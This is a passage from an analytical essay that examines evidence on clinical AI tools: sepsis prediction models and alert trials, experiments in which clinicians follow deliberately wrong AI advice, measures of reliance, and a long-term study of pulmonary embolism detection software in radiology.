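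Predictions of other outcomes can have the same problem. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. The models used demographics, information available at admission and first-day charges. A charge shows that a doctor ordered a test but not the result. The models still reached AUCs of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to published models that used the full electronic record.

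The comparison is rough because the published models used data from other patients, but it shows that a model can score well mainly by using doctors' choices. Such a model might still help a bed manager, who doesn't know what each doctor suspects. Its complementary information value could be close to zero for the doctor who placed the orders.

### The revised model

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

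When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted. But the results leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

False alarms remained common. At thresholds that caught 60% of the sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't simply copy another's.

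Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals after training it on local patients. It ran silently, so staff did not see its scores. Across 198,494 encounters, it had an AUC of 0.89. However, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and many of them were probably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Kamran and colleagues had studied only inpatients, so comparing their results with the overall AUC of 0.89 exaggerates the improvement. The comparison at the four health systems is fairer because both versions scored the same patients.

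Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test Kamran and colleagues used and reported no significant loss of accuracy. But their main definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, made a loss hard to detect. Sepsis-3 requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection, and researchers infer that suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues dated sepsis from the earlier of the two orders, so their main analysis already left out nearly all scores that came after either one.

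The AUC of 0.89 is encouraging because it mostly reflects scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75. A measure of precision rose, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients in this analysis, so the change in patients may explain some of the drop in AUC.

As a reference standard, Sepsis-3 also misses patients with sepsis if no doctor ever suspects an infection. An alert for one of these patients would count as a false alarm, although these are the patients an alert could help most. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not include sepsis that doctors never treated.

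The Sepsis-3 definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At one threshold in the study by Dutta and colleagues, the median warning came only 3.4 hours before onset. Clinicians may recognise sepsis sooner in a written case than on a busy ward, but a warning that comes before the official onset may still come after a doctor would have acted.

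The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version silently in three Boston-area hospitals, without local training. They first used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

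Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, because a nurse who sees an alert can't choose the right eight hours in hindsight. By this method, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

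The other two studies also scored predictions one at a time and got AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.86 over the next 8 or 12 hours. Part of the difference may come from local training or from the way Tuttle and colleagues averaged the results over each hour of the stay.

### Do alerts save lives?

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a different sepsis model, has produced some of the most favourable results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, summarises the main study, which Adams, Henry and colleagues published in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of about 19%, when a clinician confirmed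 the alert within three hours than when no clinician did.

The TREWS study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, although Scientific American described it as a trial whose results suggest that TREWS reduced mortality. Doctors may have confirmed an alert quickly because the patient had typical, easily treated sepsis, and hesitated when the signs were confusing.

Suppose response time makes no difference to survival. Of 1,000 patients with an alert, 600 have typical sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have an unusual form and a 20% risk. Doctors respond promptly to 80% of the typical cases and 30% of the unusual ones.

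| Response | Typical cases | Unusual cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 480 | 120 | 72 | 12% |
| Late | 120 | 280 | 68 | 17% |

Mortality is almost a third lower among patients who get a prompt response, even though the prompt response saved none of them. Statistical adjustment can remove this difference only if the record shows which cases were unusual. The bias could also make prompt responses look less effective than they are, if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients. The TREWS result is consistent with earlier treatment saving lives, but we can't tell from it how many of these patients would have died without the alerts.

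Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces alerts can overstate the benefit. Staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, so the death rate among recorded cases can fall even if no patient does better. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such before-and-after study of the Epic model, in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality with alerts, but pooling doesn't remove bias from the individual studies.

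Randomised trials give better evidence that alerts speed up treatment. The 2026 review describes one of 598 sepsis patients in a US emergency department. A warning in the record, together with a message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also had more days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 days (a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5). The trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist. In a Thai hospital, an alert from a machine-learning model raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

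An alert can change care even when doctors already suspect sepsis. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, researchers randomised 1,377 patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of missing recommended treatment. Paging their clinicians raised the share of patients with the full set of recommended orders from 21% to 30%. Mortality was 8.4% with pages and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

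SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, was much larger, with 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The alert was a simple rule rather than an AI model, and it did not use doctors' orders as inputs. It fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. All wards began with the alert running silently, and groups of wards then switched to visible alerts in random order.

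Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Adjustment was necessary because patients with visible alerts were admitted later on average, and the pandemic changed which patients the wards admitted. At admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of those without. The benefit is plausible, but the estimate depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

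Patients in the alert group were also more likely to start dialysis or a similar kidney treatment (4.5% against 3.6%) and to develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger. Both differences remained significant after adjustment. Extra treatment may have harmed some patients, though the same changes over time make these results uncertain too.

### When acting on alerts changes the data

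If alerts improve care, they make the model harder to evaluate afterwards. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients will develop organ failure unless they get early treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 40 of these 60. In one hospital, staff never see the alerts. In another, staff treat every flagged patient and prevent half of the expected cases.

| | Silent alerts | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
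| Organ failure among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Organ failure among 900 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The model looks worse in the second hospital because it helped prevent 20 cases. If that hospital retrained the model on the new data without accounting for treatment, the model would underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are and might give lower scores to the patients who most need treatment.

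This probably doesn't explain the poor results of the first Epic model. Kamran and colleagues note that their results resembled those of the 2021 validation, which had excluded hospital stays in which the model could have alerted staff.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise have received neither. Those orders can make the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the alert counts as correct. The alert also appears early because it came before the doctor's suspicion, which it caused.

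Wong, Currey and colleagues recognise that this may have inflated their results, since staff at all four health systems could see the new version's alerts. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier ones, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version, so a large distortion is less likely. But the rate could also have stayed stable because the alerts prevented some cases and led to a similar number of extra diagnoses.

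Silent testing before deployment, as in the studies by Dutta and by Tuttle, avoids both distortions. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. After deployment, a hospital could randomly hide some alerts and compare outcomes, as SCREEN did by ward. In SCREEN, staff still acknowledged about 12% of the alerts in the silent group, probably in part because patients moved between wards.

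## When the prediction is wrong: clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure

An AI model that is usually right can still harm patients if clinicians follow it when it is wrong. Clinicians rarely learn in ordinary work which predictions were wrong, so some researchers have deliberately included wrong predictions to see who follows them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this with 457 hospital clinicians and published the results in JAMA in 2023.

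### An AI model that diagnoses pneumonia from age

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have more than one of these, and each needs different treatment.

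Each clinician assessed nine cases online, according to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors. Every case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinician judged each of the three diagnoses separately. The first two cases came without AI predictions and provided a baseline. The next six came with predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

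The AI model was deliberately biased in three of the six cases with predictions. The study's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* (University of Michigan), lists three biased versions of the model. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and another always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high likelihood of heart failure. The third always predicted COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the standard model made the predictions for the other two diagnoses.

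Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. Without AI, 73% of the clinicians' judgments were correct. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the loss came from lower specificity, as expected from a model that keeps predicting disease in patients who don't have it. The clinicians had the history and laboratory results, which gave them some way to notice that the predictions didn't fit.

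If we take the figures for predictions alone at face value, biased predictions would cancel the benefit of the standard ones if about a fifth of all predictions were biased, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is 20%. This is a rough estimate. The baseline cases always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. Their apparent advantage was 2.2 points with the biased model and 1.5 points with the standard one, so the experiment gives little reason to think they helped much with either.

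### Why the heat maps did not reveal the bias

The FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This review protects patients only if clinicians can recognise bad logic.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. With the age-biased model, it highlighted the bones, which become less dense with age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these maps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the predictions. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the map highlighted irrelevant areas outside the lungs.

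Age has no location on an X-ray, so the map could only highlight visible signs of it. To recognise the bias and correct for it, a clinician had to notice that the bones were coloured, suspect that the model was estimating age, conclude that the prediction gave no information about the lungs, and then return to their own judgment. The results don't show which of these steps clinicians missed.

A map that highlights the right place can also mislead. If a model mistakes an old lung scar for pneumonia, the map will still highlight the lung, which may look reassuring. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes that such a map "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

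The clinicians in the Michigan experiment were younger than average, and most hospital clinicians have less training in reading X-rays than radiologists do. People who understood image models better might have interpreted the maps correctly. The participants may also have checked the advice less carefully in an online survey than they would at work.

### The case for explanations

Explanations may still help clinicians make better use of correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports this benefit for doctors who are not radiologists. Heat maps may also be a poor form of explanation, and clinicians might find written reasoning easier to check.

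*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The advice came from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, and the researchers left its mistakes in. One group received no advice. The other groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

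Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) than those without advice, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

Their data on wrong advice give that conclusion little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time if it had shown step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% if it had given a single diagnosis. The ranked list had the worst results of the three formats, with radiologists repeating its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong.

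Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out the cases in which the format mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. Written reasoning therefore looks more useful than a heat map, but mainly as a way to benefit from an AI model that is usually right.

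### Wrong advice labelled as human or AI

Clinicians might follow wrong predictions because they trust machines too much, or because they tend to follow any advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by changing only the stated source of the advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice written by human experts, which was wrong in two cases chosen at random. The experiment was designed to attribute the advice to an AI system half the time and to an experienced radiologist the other half.

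Radiologists were 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38% more accurate. Labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. A survey of radiologists' trust in an AI model may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it.

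Of the 138 radiologists, 38 gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, while 39 were right both times. Among the other physicians, 53 were wrong both times and 22 were right both times. Gaube and colleagues take this as evidence that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice.

Chance could produce almost the same pattern. The radiologists were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being right in each case, about 35 would be wrong twice and about 35 right twice. A hospital would need many more than two cases per person to identify who needs extra training.

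The harm from wrong advice varied between cases. It was large when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often overlook disease. A doctor who hasn't seen the abnormality has no finding that contradicts advice that the X-ray is normal.

### Mammography and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides the patient's further care. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

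| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions better than the others did, but it still correctly graded fewer than half of the mammograms shown with a wrong suggestion. The group had five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

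The radiologists never graded the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also notes. So we can't tell how much of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions comes from the harm done by wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 50% correctly on their own, right suggestions helped them about as much as wrong ones hurt them. If they would have graded 75% correctly, wrong suggestions caused nearly the whole gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice because the AI system was simulated.

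*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment at the University of Nottingham that used a real commercial model. The researchers tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The model had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and marked a harmless area in another 14.

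The readers' median sensitivity for cancers the model had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also fixated on these images slightly less often (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47) and for slightly less time. These small differences seem unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at suspicious areas and then dismissed them because the model hadn't marked them.

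In the cases with false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers did not simply copy the model. The model marks any area that scores at least 10 out of 100, and one normal mammogram had marks with scores of only 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the researchers classed the marks as false alarms. Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session.

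Other recent experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study in radiography, participants answered before and after seeing a model's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the model was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which mammogram readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

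### How to measure reliance

The simplest measure of a model's influence is how often clinicians agree with it, but they may have reached the same answer without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120 (78%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, and in the other 12 the answer changed from right to wrong.

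These 12 were among at most 39 correct answers that the model could have made wrong, because the pathologist was already wrong in at least 81 of the 120. The pathologists therefore lost at least 31% of the correct answers at risk to the model's errors, which is far below 78% but still substantial. The trial's overall result was good because the model was so rarely wrong. 477 answers changed from wrong to right, and accuracy fell in only 32.

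Switching rates avoid some of this problem by comparing the clinician's answers before and after the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework that measures how often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Neither rate measures how well someone could have done with the information available.

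Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this by comparing the person with an ideal user. They define the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI model's answer when it differs from their own. They then calculate four average scores:

- R₀ is the score from always using the better of the two, the person or the model.
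- R is the score of an ideal user who chooses between the two answers case by case.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone with the person's actual reliance level.
- B is the person's actual score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the answers. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

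Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose three clinicians read the same 200 X-rays for pneumonia. Before seeing the AI model's answers, each gives the same answer as the model on the same 140 X-rays, and 130 of those answers are right. They disagree with the model on the other 60, and the model is right on 30 of them. The model and each clinician are therefore 80% accurate alone. The model is right in 25 of the 30 disagreements where the patient was well positioned for the X-ray, but in only 5 of the 30 where the patient was turned to one side.

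An ideal user follows the model on the well-positioned X-rays and ignores it on the others. This gives 50 correct answers out of 60, and an overall accuracy of 90%. The clinicians do the following:

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the clinician follows the model | 30 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Follows it when it is right | 23 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Follows it when it is wrong | 7 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
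| Final accuracy | 88% | 76% | 84% |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Discrimination loss | 20% | 140% | 0% |

Anna and Ben each follow the model as often as the ideal user does. Anna gains eight percentage points and Ben loses four, because Ben tends to follow it on the badly positioned X-rays. Under the usual definitions, Ben relies on the model too much 19 times and too little 19 times. He needs to know when the model fails, and telling him to trust it less would not solve his problem. Clara follows the model only on well-positioned X-rays, but too rarely, so more trust would help her.

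Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an existing experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the advice too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal user would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from misjudging which questions to accept the advice on, and explanations did not significantly help with this.

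The framework is harder to apply to X-rays because it requires the clinician's own reading of each case, which neither the Michigan experiment nor the one by Dratsch and colleagues collected. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every image is unique. A program that memorises the cases overestimates it, while one that groups similar cases may underestimate it. Guo and colleagues calculate both estimates and use them as upper and lower bounds.

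### Automation bias and automation neglect

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. This is compatible with the results of the experiments with planted errors, because a clinician can give a prediction too little weight and still make a mistake by following it.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia. The AI model then gives a positive result, which is normally nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in similar patients without it. A Bayesian would raise the probability to 79%. The doctor gives the result only half the weight it deserves and stops at 56%, which still changes the call from negative to positive. If the patient turns out not to have pneumonia, this counts as automation bias in an experiment with planted errors, but as automation neglect under the updating equation.

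Low accuracy when a model's advice is wrong doesn't by itself show that clinicians trust the model too much, because someone who uses a good model correctly will sometimes follow its errors. The first ten suggestions in the mammography experiment gave radiologists good reason to expect the later ones to be correct. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, predictions that were far off sharply increased the radiologists' error, even though the average radiologist moved only a little towards the model.

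Real differences between the studies, such as the readers' experience, probably matter too. Several studies compared readers by experience and usually found that the less experienced followed wrong advice more often. But experts can also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of examinations of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct advice in nearly 16% of cases, and the experienced ones were especially reluctant to trust it.

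Skilled readers can also do worse with software assistance. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating.

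Researchers have tested the form of the advice most directly, because they randomly assigned it. Labeling the advice as coming from a human or an AI made no difference to accuracy, and heat maps made little difference. The format of a written explanation mattered more.

The error rate is a plausible explanation, but these experiments did not test it. Advice was wrong in about 2% of the pathology readings, 25% of the cases in *Do as AI say*, 30% of the main set of mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and 47% of the cases at Nottingham. These studies also differ in their readers, images and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the error rate. The task, including the slider that Agarwal and colleagues used, may also explain some of the difference, but none of these studies had the same clinicians state a probability for some cases and choose a category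 for others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability as a likely influence on automation bias. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that making users feel responsible for their decisions could reduce this bias, though his experiment did not test this. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before opening the model's output. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that tested this approach with people predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first were not clearly more accurate than those who saw the AI model's prediction straight away, but Guo and colleagues found that the two groups' baselines differed, which makes the comparison less certain.

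## What radiologists do with AI models in daily practice

The experiments on stored cases lasted a few sessions, while radiologists in daily practice may use the same AI model for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists at a large academic health system who used software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. The health system's eight sites introduced the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

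### The alert and the queue

A doctor who suspects a pulmonary embolism orders a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels look white. A clot appears as a darker area inside a vessel, and the radiologist has to search hundreds of images for it. More than 30% of patients with an embolism die without treatment, compared with fewer than 10% with it. A false diagnosis also does harm, because the blood thinners used as treatment can cause serious bleeding.

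The AI model checks each scan for a clot as the scan enters the radiologists' queue and gives a yes-or-no result. If it detects a clot, the software moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the key image and a heat map. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

The new queue order could rarely help because, for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after someone had already opened the scan. The alert therefore worked mostly as a second opinion during the reading, and faster triage is unlikely to explain any of the other results.

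### Agreement is not accuracy

Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the AI model flagged, and found none in 97% of the scans that it did not flag. These figures give each radiologist equal weight. Counting each scan equally, the results per 1,000 scans were:

| | Radiologist diagnoses a clot | Radiologist finds no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI model flags a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI model does not | 16 | 878 |

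In the table, radiologists disagreed with the AI model on 17 of the 106 scans it flagged and 16 of the 894 it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. A simpler explanation may be that the two kinds of disagreement are about equally common, but far fewer scans were flagged, so the disagreements make up a larger share of them. The same gap appears when the model is compared with the radiologists' readings, which it never saw. It flagged 85% of the clots they diagnosed and agreed with 98% of their negative readings.

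The study has no independent reference standard. The radiologist's diagnosis comes from the signed report, so a clot that both the radiologist and the AI model missed counts as agreement, and so does a false alarm that the radiologist accepted. Overall agreement was 96.7%, but two readers who each randomly called about 10.5% of scans positive would agree on 81%.

Software can agree with radiologists on nearly every scan and still miss a sizable share of clots. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that in a study at Northwell Health in New York, software from Aidoc matched the radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. According to RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, the software also missed 15% of the confirmed clots.

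### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI model's flags in the first year after the rollout and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from experience that most flags were right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, as the experiments on automation bias suggest they might. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both possibilities and add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI model to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

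The rejection rate can fall because radiologists learn which flags to trust or because of automation bias, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose 88 of every 100 clots the model flags at one hospital are real. In the first year, radiologists reject the 12 false flags and 18 real ones. In the second year, they reject only the false ones, so 18 more patients get the treatment they need. At another hospital, only 70 of every 100 flags are real. Radiologists reject all 30 false flags in the first year but only 12 in the second, so 18 patients take blood thinners for a clot they don't have. In both hospitals, the rejection rate falls from 30% to 12%.

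If nothing else had changed, the fall in rejections should have raised the number of diagnoses. The AI model flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting another 18 of every 100 flags would add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot did not visibly change, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of this size. The patients also changed, since emergency departments ordered 75% of the scans after the rollout, up from 56% before. The flags may also have become more accurate, which would have reduced rejections even if radiologists had not changed, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the software's core functions as constant.

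Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI model's flags. In the first year, the median radiologist rejected about 20% of flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about 65%. By the fifth year, the median had fallen to zero, but the 95th percentile was still about 50%. Some of this spread is probably chance, because a radiologist who sees only two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read about seven each with the AI model and saw less than one flag on average.

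Radiologists' years of experience had no clear relation to how often they accepted flags. Women accepted 88% of flags and men 82%, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.037) and was one of several the researchers tested.

The software also recorded when a radiologist moved the cursor over the flagged image. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of flags. Those who did it least (8% of alerts) and those who did it most (45%) each accepted only 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who did it least ignored the alerts, while those who did it most examined them critically. That is plausible, but we don't know which group made better diagnoses.

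### What follow-up scans can settle

A second scan might show whether the radiologist or the AI model was right about the first. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI prediction, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist's reading of the first scan differed from the AI prediction for only 74 of these 1,375 patients.

| First scan | Patients | Both find no clot on the second scan | Both find a clot | Only the radiologist finds a clot |
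|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 26 (54%) | 7 (15%) | 15 (31%) |
| Only the AI model found a clot | 26 | 17 (65%) | 8 (31%) | 1 (4%) |

Clots can dissolve within weeks, especially during treatment, so the 26 cases in the first row don't show that the radiologists were mistaken. Even when the radiologist and the AI model had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. A clot on the second scan may also be new, so the eight patients in the second row don't prove that the radiologist missed one on the first scan.

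The patients who came back are also unusual, because doctors probably rescanned those who were getting worse or whose first result was in doubt. This is another case of selective labels. A panel of specialists would provide a better answer by rereading the disputed first scans, of which there were only about 1,000.

### Workload, speed and deaths

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI model may have improved workflow without harming patients, because each radiologist read more scans while speed and mortality stayed about the same. Their figures provide limited support for this.

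| | Before the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Hours from order to diagnosis | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| Hours from order to diagnosis, clot found | 3.23 | 3.61 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 4.34% | 5.13% |
| Deaths within one year | 11.71% | 11.84% |

Monthly scan volume had already tripled between 2013 and 2020, and fewer radiologists shared the work after the rollout, so the number of scans per radiologist could have doubled without help from AI. Ten scans a month are also a small part of a radiologist's job. The time from order to diagnosis rose by about nine minutes overall and by 23 minutes for patients with a clot, but it includes the wait for the scanner, so it is a poor measure of reading time.

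The rise in 30-day mortality is about five times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the AI model harmed anyone. The comparison is unadjusted, the pandemic began a few months after the first sites started, and more patients came from emergency departments. The nearly unchanged one-year mortality doesn't prove that the model is safe either, because radiologists and the model disagreed on only 3.3% of scans. Even if how they resolved those cases had changed those patients' risk of death by five percentage points, average mortality would have changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

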